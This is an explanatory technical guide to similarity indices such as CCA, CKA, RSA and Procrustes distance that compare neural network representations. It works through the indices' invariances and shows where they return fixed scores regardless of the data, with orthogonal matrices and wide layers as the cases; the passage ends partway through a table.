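# How to Check Whether a Similarity Index Can Tell Neural Representations Apart

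## What similarity indices compute

A similarity index is a function that takes two matrices from neural networks and returns one number that measures how alike they are. The matrices usually hold activations, the values that a layer's neurons take while the network processes a set of inputs. Researchers use these indices to find out whether networks with different random starting points learn the same internal representations, which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, and whether image models and language models grow more alike as they get bigger. Neuroscientists use the same indices to compare brains with networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogs more than 30 of them.

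Suppose a researcher has 1,000 images and a reference network with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, and wants to rank three larger models, each 2,048 neurons wide, by how closely they resemble it. The researcher uses the mean canonical correlation, a common index defined below, and gets 1.00 for all three. These scores don't show that the models have learned everything the reference network has, because a table of random numbers with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns would also score 1.00. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that a whole family of indices cannot distinguish between full-rank layers that have at least as many neurons as there are examples. An index's formula can also fix its score in other cases. Min and Wang (2025) showed in *DOCS* that several standard indices give the same score to any two orthogonal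 matrices (square matrices that rotate or reflect space without stretching it).

### The matrices

Running a network on n inputs and recording one layer of p neurons gives a representation matrix X with n rows and p columns. Row i is the layer's response to input i, and column j is the activity of neuron j across all the inputs. In a convolutional network, the response to an image is a grid of numbers, which researchers usually flatten into one row, so p can be very large. A second network, run on the same inputs in the same order, gives Y. The two widths, p₁ for X and p₂ for Y, may differ, and the usual convention is p₁ ≤ p₂.

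Most of the formulas below assume that each column has been centered by subtracting its mean. In matrix form, this replaces X with HX, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ and 1 is a column of n ones. Centering removes each neuron's average activity and leaves only how its activity varies from example to example.

The Gram matrix of X is the n by n matrix K = XXᵀ. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product between the responses to examples i and j, which is large and positive when the layer responds similarly to the two examples. K also determines the distance between any two responses, because the squared distance between responses i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Rotating the neurons does not change K, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ for any orthogonal matrix Q.

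*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) sorts similarity indices into those that align the neurons of one network with those of the other, and those that compare how each network relates the examples to one another. The definitions below follow that order.

The Frobenius norm, ‖A‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the matrix A. The nuclear norm, nuc(A), is the sum of A's singular values, which are the factors by which A stretches space along its principal directions. The columns of Q_X form an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by the columns of X, meaning that they have length one and are perpendicular to one another.

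### Indices that align neurons

**Linear regression R²** is the share of the variance in X that linear combinations of Y's neurons can reproduce.

R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖² = ‖Q_Yᵀ X‖² / ‖X‖²

The second form follows because the best fit is the projection of X onto the space that Y's columns span, and the residual is perpendicular to that projection. Regression is not symmetric, so predicting X from Y generally gives a different score from predicting Y from X.

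**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** measures how far the columns of the two matrices span the same space. It finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair among sums uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. This gives p₁ canonical correlations ρᵢ, which are the singular values of Q_Yᵀ Q_X. Two summaries are in use:

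mean squared correlation: R²_CCA = (1/p₁) Σ ρᵢ² = ‖Q_Yᵀ Q_X‖² / p₁

mean correlation: ρ̄_CCA = (1/p₁) Σ ρᵢ = nuc(Q_Yᵀ Q_X) / p₁

The mean squared correlation is never larger than the mean correlation, because no ρᵢ exceeds 1. It equals the R² for predicting Q_X, instead of X, from Y. CCA is therefore regression with every direction in X weighted equally, no matter how little the layer's activity varies along it.

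That equal weighting is a nuisance when the weak directions are mostly noise. **Singular vector CCA (SVCCA)** therefore keeps only the strongest principal components of each matrix, usually enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, and runs CCA on what remains. **Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA)** keeps all the directions but replaces the plain mean by a weighted one:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

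Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's neurons that CCA found, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X, so a correlation gets more weight when its hᵢ accounts for more of the original activity. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the dot products and the correlations in this formula turns PWCCA into the regression R². PWCCA is not always computed this way, though. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) follows the original code and sets αᵢ to the sum of the absolute entries of hᵢ, which can produce a different score from the same matrices.

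**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** is the difference that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of one matrix onto the other.

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(XᵀY))

The right-hand side comes from expanding the squared norm. Only the term tr(YᵀXQ) depends on Q, and its maximum is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The index is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match and larger numbers mean less similarity. The minimum over Q requires matrices of equal width, but the nuclear norm formula does not. Harvey and colleagues showed that applying the formula to matrices of unequal width is equivalent to padding the narrower one with columns of zeros.

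### Indices that compare examples

The alternative is to leave the neurons unaligned and compare the two Gram matrices. The obvious way is to multiply them entry by entry and add up. The result has a second reading, which follows from reordering the sums:

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = Σᵢⱼ (Σₐ XᵢₐXⱼₐ)(Σ_b Yᵢ_bYⱼ_b) = Σₐ_b (Σᵢ XᵢₐYᵢ_b)² = ‖YᵀX‖²

The left side sums over pairs of examples and measures how closely the two networks match in which examples they represent as similar. The right side sums the squared dot products of pairs of neurons, one from each network. The two sides are always equal, so an index built on this quantity compares examples and neurons at once, and one can compute it from whichever matrix is smaller, n by n or p₂ by p₁.

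**Linear HSIC**, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion with a dot-product kernel, is the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron of X and each neuron of Y.

HSIC = ‖YᵀX‖² / (n − 1)²

It has no upper limit: doubling all the activations in X multiplies it by four.

**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** is the cosine of the angle between the two representations' centered Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector. It therefore does not depend on the overall scale of either representation.

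CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA is 0 when no neuron of X correlates with any neuron of Y, and 1 when one Gram matrix is a multiple of the other. Statisticians have long called this quantity the RV coefficient. Replacing the dot product with another measure of similarity between examples, such as a Gaussian function of their distance, gives nonlinear versions. Kornblith and colleagues found that these mostly agreed with the linear version. "CKA" alone usually means linear CKA. The benchmark paper *ReSi* (2024) lists CKA among the most commonly used measures.

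**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. For each network, it computes the dissimilarity between every pair of the n examples, which gives a list of n(n − 1)/2 values, and then it correlates the two networks' lists. The dissimilarity measure and the type of correlation are left to the user. The original version used one minus the Pearson correlation between responses as the dissimilarity and Spearman's rank correlation to compare the lists, so the score is high when the pairs have the same order in both networks, from most to least alike. Euclidean distance is a common alternative measure of dissimilarity. RSA and linear CKA are closely related, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) points out, because both in essence compare XXᵀ with YYᵀ.

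**The mutual k-nearest-neighbor score** uses only the closest examples. For each example i, find the k examples nearest to it in X and the k nearest in Y, and take the share that the two sets have in common. The score is the average of those shares:

m = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)|

A score of 1 means that every example has the same k neighbors in both networks, and 0 means that no example has any neighbor in common. The order of the neighbors doesn't affect the score. Huh and colleagues, who introduced the score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), preferred it to CKA because CKA also counts how precisely two networks agree about unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The score depends a good deal on k, which is usually 10. It necessarily approaches 1 as k approaches the number of examples, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) illustrates by varying k.

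### What leaves each index unchanged

An index is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either matrix never changes the score. Three kinds of transformation matter most here. An invertible linear transformation replaces X by XA, where A is any invertible matrix. It can stretch some directions, shrink others and mix neurons, and a following linear layer could undo it. An orthogonal transformation replaces X by XQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, and only rotates or reflects, which includes renumbering the neurons. Uniform scaling multiplies every entry by the same positive number. Invertible linear transformations include the other two, so a plain "yes" in the first column of the table below implies "yes" in the rest.

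| Index | Invertible linear | Orthogonal | Uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression R² (predicting X from Y) | Y only | yes | yes |
| CCA, both summaries | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | only if it keeps the same subspace | yes | yes |
| PWCCA | no | no | yes |
| Procrustes distance | no | yes | no |
| Linear HSIC | no | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes |
| RSA, Pearson then Spearman | no | no | yes |
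| RSA, Euclidean then Spearman | no | yes | yes |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbor | no | yes | yes |

Most of these entries come from tables in papers by Kornblith and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues. The two RSA rows differ because Pearson correlation subtracts each example's average over the neurons, and a rotation changes that average. Dividing each matrix by its norm first makes Procrustes distance invariant to scaling. Researchers disagree about which invariances an index should have, but an index cannot detect a transformation it is invariant to.

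### Four inputs, worked through

Take four pictures: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. One network has a single neuron that responds to color, and another has a single neuron that responds to shape:

x = (1, 1, −1, −1)

y = (1, −1, 1, −1)

A third network, Z = [x y], has both neurons. All columns already have mean zero. The products needed are xᵀx = yᵀy = 4 and xᵀy = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

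For the two single neurons, CKA(x, y) = 0² / (4 × 4) = 0. In this set of pictures, knowing a picture's color doesn't help predict its shape.

For x and Z, the product Zᵀx is (4, 0), with squared norm 16. The matrix ZᵀZ is 4 times the 2 by 2 identity, with norm √(16 + 16) = 5.66. So CKA(x, Z) = 16 / (4 × 5.66) = 0.71.

For CCA, dividing each column by its length, 2, gives the orthonormal bases, and Q_Zᵀ Q_x = (1, 0). The only canonical correlation is 1, so both CCA summaries equal 1.

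The gap between 0.71 and 1 comes entirely from the denominators. CCA divides by p₁, the number of neurons in the narrower network. Z contains everything in x, so the CCA score is 1, and the extra shape neuron does not lower it. CKA divides by the size of both Gram matrices, and the shape neuron makes Z's Gram matrix bigger without adding to the agreement with x. Kornblith and colleagues show that R²_CCA exactly equals the CKA of the two orthonormal bases multiplied by √(p₂/p₁). Here the columns are already perpendicular and equally long, so switching to the bases does not change CKA, and the relation gives 0.71 × √2 ≈ 1. Both scores are correct because CCA measures whether Z contains x, while CKA measures whether Z and x arrange the four pictures in the same way.

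The other indices spread out further on the same matrices:

| Index | x and y | x and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Regression R² | 0 | 1 for x from Z, 0.5 for Z from x |
| CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA | 0 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 2.83 | 2 |
| Linear HSIC | 0 | 1.78 |
| Linear CKA | 0 | 0.71 |
| RSA, Euclidean then Spearman | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbor, k = 1 | 0 | 0.5 on average |

RSA gives two unrelated features a score of −0.5 rather than 0 because it leaves out the comparison of each picture with itself. Among these four pictures, any two that share a color must differ in shape, so the two lists of distances are negatively correlated. The neighbor score for x and Z is an average because every picture has two equally near neighbors in Z, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) fixes a tie-breaking rule for this reason. With k = 3, every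 pair of representations would score 1, including x and y, because each picture has only three possible neighbors.

Centering matters even in this small example. If we add 10 to every activation, x becomes (11, 11, 9, 9) and y becomes (11, 9, 11, 9). The centered CKA is still 0. Without centering, the same formula gives 400² / (404 × 404) = 0.98, because both neurons are now always strongly active, and this shared high activation raises the score.

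Finally, multiply the shape neuron in Z by 10, to get Z′ = [x 10y]. This is an invertible linear transformation of Z, and CCA stays at 1. CKA falls from 0.71 to 0.01. The reason is visible when one writes both indices in terms of principal directions. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the unit eigenvectors of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with eigenvalues λᵢ and μⱼ that measure the variance along each:

R²_CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁

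CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

CKA is CCA with each overlap weighted by variance, and in Z′ the color direction carries only 1 percent of the variance. The SVCCA score drops even more abruptly, from 1 to 0, because the shape neuron alone now explains just over 99 percent of the variance and SVCCA therefore discards color at the usual threshold.

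## Working out what an index returns for orthogonal matrices

You can check a similarity index without data by substituting two orthogonal matrices X and Y into its formula and simplifying. If X and Y cancel and only their size remains, the index gives every pair of that size the same score, however much the two matrices differ. The algebra is short because QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I for any orthogonal matrix Q, so most products reduce to the identity. An orthogonal representation matrix has as many neurons as examples. Its rows have length one and zero dot product with one another, so the layer's response to each example is equally unlike its response to every other.

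### Three kinds of behavior

Min and Wang divide indices into three classes by their scores on square orthogonal matrices. An index is **constant** on orthogonal matrices if s(X, Y) equals the same number C for every size n and all orthogonal n by n matrices X and Y. It is **dimension-dependent** if s(X, Y) equals a number C(n) that depends only on n. It is **discriminative** if s(X, Y) ≠ s(X′, Y′) for some pairs (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) of orthogonal matrices, all of the same size.

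The definition of a dimension-dependent index, as worded, also covers a constant index, whose C(n) is the same for every n. The separate name is useful because a score that changes with n looks informative. Plotting such an index for matrices of several sizes will show high and low values that reflect only the sizes.

### The scores, index by index

Min and Wang prove their results without centering the columns. The proofs all rest on one fact, that YᵀX is itself orthogonal:

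(YᵀX)ᵀ(YᵀX) = XᵀYYᵀX = XᵀX = I

All n singular values of an orthogonal n by n matrix equal 1, so its squared Frobenius norm and its nuclear norm both equal n.

**Regression.** The columns of Y already form an orthonormal basis, so Q_Y = Y.

R² = ‖YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖² = n / n = 1

The n columns of Y span the whole n-dimensional space, so linear combinations of them can reproduce any X at all.

For CCA, Q_X = X, Q_Y = Y, and p₁ = n. The mean squared correlation, ‖YᵀX‖²/n, and the mean correlation, nuc(YᵀX)/n, both equal 1.

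**SVCCA.** If SVCCA discards no directions, as the proof assumes, it is the same as CCA and gives 1. With the usual 99 percent threshold, this holds for n below 100, because dropping even one of n equally strong directions would lose more than 1 percent of the variance. From n = 100 on, SVCCA does drop directions, and which ones it drops depends on the numerical software because they are all equally strong. At n = 100, the two 99-dimensional subspaces it keeps share at least 98 dimensions, so the score still lies between 0.99 and 1.

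**Linear HSIC.**

HSIC = ‖YᵀX‖² / (n − 1)² = n / (n − 1)²

This is 0.44 for n = 4, 0.12 for n = 10 and 0.01 for n = 100.

**Linear CKA.** Both XᵀX and YᵀY are the identity, whose norm is √n.

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) = n / (√n √n) = 1

Most software centers the columns first, which replaces X and Y by HX and HY. The numerator that HSIC and CKA share then becomes

‖YᵀHX‖² = tr(XᵀHYYᵀHX) = tr(XᵀHX) = tr(H) = n − 1

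Centering the columns changes HSIC from n/(n − 1)² to 1/(n − 1). In CKA, each norm in the denominator changes from √n to √(n − 1), and the score stays at 1. The regression score also stays at 1. For CCA, the n centered columns span only n − 1 dimensions, so there are n − 1 canonical correlations. They all equal 1, so their mean is 1, but a program that divides their sum by the number of neurons will return (n − 1)/n.

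The summary table in the same paper has two errors that matter to anyone who uses it to pick an index. It marks linear HSIC as asymmetric, although ‖YᵀX‖ = ‖XᵀY‖. It also marks the mean squared CCA correlation as not equal to 1 when a matrix is compared with itself, although ‖Q_XᵀQ_X‖²/p₁ = 1 for any X.

### Why rotation invariance leaves only one score

These results share a cause. Any orthogonal Y equals X times a rotation (or a reflection, which the word covers from here on):

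Y = XXᵀY = XR, where R = XᵀY

If rotating either matrix leaves an index unchanged, then

s(X, Y) = s(X, XR) = s(X, X) = s(I, I)

The last step rotates both copies of X by Xᵀ, turning each into the identity. A rotation-invariant index therefore gives every pair of n by n orthogonal matrices the same score it gives the identity compared with itself. If the index gives identical matrices a score of 1, this score is 1. Linear HSIC isn't normalized this way, so its score depends on n.

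The argument works only if the index is invariant to a separate rotation of each matrix. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting language models, proves that centered linear CKA has this property. The plain difference ‖X − Y‖ does not, because rotating X and Y together preserves it but rotating only one of them changes it. Its value can therefore differ from one pair of orthogonal matrices to another.

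The same reasoning applies to any group of transformations. A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. These conditions divide matrices into classes, and two matrices are in the same class when some transformation in the group turns one into the other. Klabunde and colleagues note that an index invariant to the group can tell apart only matrices from different classes. All orthogonal n by n matrices belong to a single class under rotation, so an index invariant to rotation gives them all the same score.

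An index that is invariant to a smaller group of transformations can tell more matrices apart. For example, the permutation version of Procrustes distance only renumbers the neurons, reordering X's columns to bring X as close as possible to Y. It gives 0 to any two permutation matrices (identity matrices with reordered columns), since renumbering turns each into the other. But renumbering can't turn the identity into every orthogonal matrix, so some orthogonal pairs score above 0. CCA is invariant to a larger group, all invertible linear transformations, so it can tell fewer matrices apart. Without centering, it gives 1 to every pair of invertible n by n matrices, orthogonal or not.

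An index can also return the same value for every pair of orthogonal matrices without being rotation-invariant, so showing that it lacks this invariance does not show that it can tell such matrices apart. PWCCA, for example, is not rotation-invariant, because its weights depend on the individual columns of X. But every canonical correlation between two orthogonal matrices is 1, so their weighted mean is 1 whatever the weights.

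A reader who has only the source code can run the check numerically in a few minutes by computing s(I, I) and then s(I, Q) for several random orthogonal matrices Q. Any linear algebra library can produce Q by a QR decomposition of a random square matrix. If the scores agree up to rounding, the index does not separate orthogonal matrices of that size. Repeating the test at a second size shows whether the common score depends on n.

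### Distances and nearest neighbors

By the group argument, the rotation R = XᵀY maps X exactly onto Y, so the Procrustes distance is 0. The nuclear norm formula gives the same result, √(n + n − 2n) = 0. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* proves that a distance of this type is 0 only when an allowed transformation links the two matrices. Under Procrustes distance, any two orthogonal matrices are therefore the same representation.

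RSA on Euclidean distances is undefined for orthogonal matrices. Any two rows are perpendicular and have length one, so they lie √(1 + 1 − 0) = √2 apart, and each network's list of distances holds n(n − 1)/2 copies of √2. The correlation of two constant lists is 0 divided by 0. Some programs return an error value, but others return an ordinary-looking number because rounding makes the computed distances differ in their last digits, and Spearman correlation ranks those differences.

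RSA and CKA both compare relations between examples, yet one is undefined here and the other gives a perfect score. The difference lies in the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which RSA leaves out. For uncentered orthogonal matrices the Gram matrix is the identity, so the diagonal is all that CKA has to compare, and two diagonals of ones agree perfectly. The score of 1 contains no information about how either network relates different examples. (Debiased CKA, a corrected version, removes the diagonal.)

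Nearest neighbors fail for the same reason as Euclidean RSA. Every example is exactly the same distance from the other n − 1. Klabunde and colleagues require each of the k nearest neighbors to be strictly more similar than every non-neighbor, and no set of fewer than n − 1 examples meets that requirement. In practice, the score depends on how the program breaks ties, which few papers report. A program that takes tied examples in the order of the data picks the same neighbors for both matrices and gives a score of 1. A program that breaks ties at random gives k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,000.

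RSA on correlation distance behaves differently because it is not rotation-invariant. For an orthogonal X, let aᵢ be the sum of row i divided by √n. The correlation between rows i and j works out as

rᵢⱼ = −aᵢaⱼ / √((1 − aᵢ²)(1 − aⱼ²))

The RSA score can vary between pairs of orthogonal matrices. For example, let X have the rows (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which gives a = (0.7, −0.1, 0.5, 0.5). The RSA score between X and itself is 1. Swapping the first two rows of X gives another orthogonal matrix, and the RSA score between X and this new matrix is −0.09.

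This version of RSA is discriminative by the third definition, but it can still give very different orthogonal matrices the same score. The score depends on an orthogonal matrix only through its n row sums, so any two with the same row sums get the same score. An orthogonal matrix with 1,000 rows has 499,500 free parameters but only 1,000 row sums.

The definition requires only two unequal scores. An index would qualify if it returned 0.5 for every orthogonal pair except one, or if it returned the top left entry of YᵀX. Even Euclidean RSA, which in exact arithmetic gives every orthogonal pair the same score, would qualify on a computer where rounding errors made the scores differ. Min and Wang establish that their index, DOCS, is discriminative by giving two pairs of 3 by 3 matrices that score 0.88 and 0.76. To rank models, an index must also give higher scores to pairs that are more alike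 in the respect that matters, which the definition does not require.

The table gives the score of any two orthogonal n by n matrices.

| Index | Columns not centered | Columns centered | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression R² | 1 | 1 | constant |
| CCA, both summaries | 1 | 1, averaged over n − 1 correlations | constant |
| SVCCA, nothing discarded | 1 | 1 | constant |
| PWCCA | 1 | 1 | constant |
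| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | constant |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0 | constant |
| Linear HSIC | n/(n − 1)² | 1/(n − 1) | dimension-dependent |
| RSA, Euclidean then Spearman | undefined | undefined | no valid score |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbor | set by the tie-breaking rule | set by the tie-breaking rule | no valid score |
| RSA, Pearson then Spearman | varies | varies | discriminative |

### The identity against a Hadamard matrix

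A Hadamard matrix has entries of 1 and −1 only, and perpendicular columns. Dividing the 4 by 4 version by 2 makes every column length one and the matrix orthogonal. Let X be the 4 by 4 identity and let Y have these rows:

½ (1, 1, 1, 1)

½ (1, −1, 1, −1)

½ (1, 1, −1, −1)

½ (1, −1, −1, 1)

The two codes look very different. In X, each example activates only one of the four neurons. In Y, each example activates all four with equal magnitude, and the examples differ only in the signs of the activations. The entrywise products of X and Y sum to 0, and ‖X − Y‖ = √8 ≈ 2.83.

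Since X is the identity, YᵀX = Yᵀ, which has 16 entries of size ½. Its squared norm is 16 × ¼ = 4. Both XᵀX and YᵀY are the identity, with norm √4 = 2. So CKA = 4/(2 × 2) = 1, regression R² = 4/4 = 1, and HSIC = 4/9 ≈ 0.44. The singular values of Yᵀ are all 1, so both CCA summaries equal 1. Procrustes distance is √(4 + 4 − 8) = 0.

Centering makes the two matrices look even less alike but barely changes the scores. The first neuron of Y has the same activity for all four examples, so centering sets it to 0 throughout and leaves Y with three active neurons, while X still has four. The shared numerator falls from 4 to 3, HSIC falls to 3/9 = 0.33, and CKA is 3/(√3 × √3) = 1. The centered Gram matrices are identical, with 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 everywhere else.

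Euclidean RSA is undefined because all distances are √2 in both matrices. The correlation version of RSA is also undefined for this pair, although it can score other orthogonal pairs. Every two rows of X have a correlation of −⅓, so X's list of correlations does not vary, and the first row of Y has no variance, so its correlation with the other rows is undefined. The neighbor score with k = 1 is 1 if ties go to the first example listed and ⅓ on average if ties are broken at random.

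For the permutation version of Procrustes distance, the best renumbering lines up X's four ones with four entries of +½ in Y. This reduces the squared difference from 8 to 4, so the distance is 2. Comparing the identity with a renumbered identity gives 0, so this index separates the two cases. Whether it should separate them depends on whether individual neurons are meaningful in the comparison.

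### Where the collapse stops

Everything so far needs square matrices. A tall matrix X, with more examples than neurons, can still have p orthonormal columns, so that XᵀX = I, but XXᵀ is then the projection onto the span of those columns rather than the identity. The step Y = XXᵀY therefore holds only if Y's columns lie in that span, and in general no rotation of the neurons turns X into Y.

For two centered n by p matrices with orthonormal columns, CKA becomes

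CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / p = (1/p) Σ ρᵢ²

Linear CKA, the regression R² and the mean squared CCA correlation are all equal here. They measure how much the two column spaces overlap, from 0 if the spaces are perpendicular to 1 if they coincide. Linear HSIC ranges from 0 to p/(n − 1)², and Procrustes distance from 0 to √(2p).

For example, the last three columns of the Hadamard matrix each sum to zero, so they are already centered. For the four pictures of red and blue circles and squares, the third column is the color neuron x, the second is the shape neuron y, and the fourth is their product, w = (1, −1, −1, 1). As before, the CKA between x and y is 0. The CKA between [x y] and [x w] is 0.5, because the two spaces share one of their two dimensions. The CKA between all three columns and any other three centered orthonormal columns is 1, because centered columns for four examples lie in the same three-dimensional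 space, and both sets span it.

Orthonormal columns thus lose their ability to produce different scores gradually, as p approaches n − 1. Two p-dimensional subspaces of an (n − 1)-dimensional space must share at least 2p − (n − 1) dimensions. CKA therefore cannot fall below 2 − (n − 1)/p once p exceeds half of n − 1. With 101 examples, the lowest possible scores are:

| Neurons p | Lowest possible CKA |
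|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 0 |
| 60 | 0.33 |
| 75 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 0.89 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 |

The standard indices need not be constant on tall matrices with orthonormal columns, even though Min and Wang state their main theorem for tall matrices. The pair in their proof is a special case. X consists of the first m columns of the identity, and Y has an m by m normalized Hadamard matrix at the top and zeros below. Y is X times that Hadamard matrix, so the two are related by a rotation, and a rotation-invariant index must give the pair the same score as X compared with itself. Not all tall pairs with orthonormal columns are related by a rotation.

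### When orthogonal inputs arise

A layer's activations rarely form an exactly orthogonal matrix, but a weaker condition is enough for the Gram-based indices. The examples must be orthogonal inputs, meaning that their representations have equal length and zero dot product with one another, so XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Linear CKA is then 1 for any two matrices that meet this condition, even if they differ in width and scale.

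One-hot codes that give each example its own neuron, such as a table of one-hot vectors for distinct words, meet this condition exactly. One-hot class labels do not meet it when several examples share a class, because those examples have identical rows and the Gram matrix contains blocks of ones.

Whitening also produces matrices with orthonormal columns, by rescaling and mixing the neurons. Kornblith and colleagues prove that it makes a rotation-invariant index invariant to all invertible linear transformations. If the centered activations span all n − 1 available dimensions, whitening gives every network the same centered Gram matrix, so CKA computed afterward is 1 for any pair of networks.

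Very wide random features meet the condition approximately. Let Z hold n examples and d independent random features with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ/d is close to 1, and each off-diagonal entry is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. As d grows with n fixed, ZZᵀ/d approaches the identity. The width d has to be large compared with n because the squares of the n − 1 off-diagonal entries in each row add up to about n/d.

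How close to orthogonal is too close? For CKA there is an exact answer in terms of the effective dimension D, which is the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. D counts the directions that carry the variance, and it reaches its maximum of n − 1 when the centered Gram matrix is a multiple of H, the centered Gram matrix of orthogonal inputs. The cosine of the angle between X's centered Gram matrix and H is √(D/(n − 1)). Angles obey the triangle inequality: if two Gram matrices each make an angle θ with H, the angle between them is at most 2θ. So if both representations have effective dimension D,

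CKA ≥ cos 2θ = 2D/(n − 1) − 1

When D is at 90 percent of its maximum, no two representations can score below 0.8, even if they have nothing else in common. At 99 percent, the lowest possible score is 0.98. D takes one line of code to compute, and a high value means that most scores on the CKA scale are impossible.

The same cosine is the CKA score when only one of the two matrices is orthogonal:

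CKA(X, orthogonal) = √(D/(n − 1))

The score depends on X only through D. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a closely related bound for a representation with strong random noise spread over many neurons. The noise pushes the representation's Gram matrix toward the identity, and its CKA with a clean representation of k dimensions falls to roughly √(k/n) or less. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, this bound is roughly 0.1, even if the two networks are identical apart from the noise. If both networks have noise this strong and widely spread, both Gram matrices approach the identity and CKA rises toward 1.

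A comparison with a single orthogonal matrix can miss differences between representations, as the four pictures show. If each picture has its own neuron, comparing this one-hot code with the color neuron x gives a CKA of √(1/3) = 0.58, because a single neuron has D = 1. The shape neuron y also scores 0.58, as would any other single neuron whose activity varies across the pictures.

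## Checking for more neurons than examples

A layer often has more neurons than the researcher has examples, which is enough to fix the score of CCA and some related indices. Checking for this requires only the widths of the two layers, p₁ and p₂, and the number of examples, n. If either width reaches n − 1, CCA will almost always return 1. If the two widths add up to more than n − 1, some canonical correlations must equal 1 whatever the networks have learned.

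### The theorem and its proof

Kornblith and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 1. Let X and Y be n by p matrices of rank n, which requires p ≥ n. Let s be an index invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument, so that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible p by p matrix A and every Z. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

The proof constructs an A that turns X into Y:

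1. The n rows of X are independent vectors in p dimensions. Add p − n more rows that form a basis for the vectors perpendicular to all of them. The result, X′, is square and invertible.
2. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. It is invertible because both factors are.
4. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
5. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

For example, let X have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let Y have the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). The extra rows are (0, 0, 1) for X and (1, −2, 1) for Y. X′ is the identity, so A = Y′, which is invertible because its determinant is −18. The first two rows of A are Y, so XA = Y. In terms of the group argument for orthogonal matrices, all n by p matrices of rank n belong to a single class.

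Centering lowers the threshold by one, to a width of n − 1, because centered columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Let U be an n by n − 1 matrix whose orthonormal columns span that space. The centered matrix is HX = UUᵀX, so the n − 1 rows of UᵀX determine it. If UᵀX and UᵀY both have rank n − 1, the same proof gives an invertible A with UᵀXA = UᵀY. Multiplying on the left by U gives HXA = HY, so the score is fixed.

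### Shared dimensions below the threshold

Narrower layers have a milder form of the same problem. The minimum overlap between two sets of orthonormal columns has a counterpart for any two layers. If their centered columns span p₁ and p₂ dimensions, then

shared dimensions ≥ p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1)

Any vector in the overlap is both a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons. Bykhovskaya and Gorin explain in *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) that canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between two spaces. The angle for a shared dimension is 0, so each shared dimension gives a correlation of exactly 1. Bykhovskaya and Gorin point out in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* (2023) that these correlations carry no information about how the underlying variables are related.

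With 1,001 examples and two layers of 600 neurons each, at least 600 + 600 − 1,000 = 200 of the 600 correlations equal 1, so the mean squared correlation is at least 200/600, or about 0.33.

Unrelated layers score well above that minimum. The mean squared correlation is the average squared length of the columns of Q_X after projection onto the space that Y's columns span. A random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions has, on average, 600/1,000 of its squared length in any given 600-dimensional subspace, so the expected score of unrelated layers is p₂/(n − 1) = 0.6. The 200 correlations of 1 contribute 0.33 to this, and the other 400, whose squares average 0.4, contribute 0.27.

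The table repeats the calculation for two 600-neuron layers and different numbers of examples. Its last column uses a formula that Wachter derived in 1980 for the canonical correlations of large, unrelated data sets.

| Examples | Correlations that must equal 1 | Lowest possible mean squared correlation | Mean squared correlation, unrelated layers | Mean correlation, unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
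| 601 | 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 801 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
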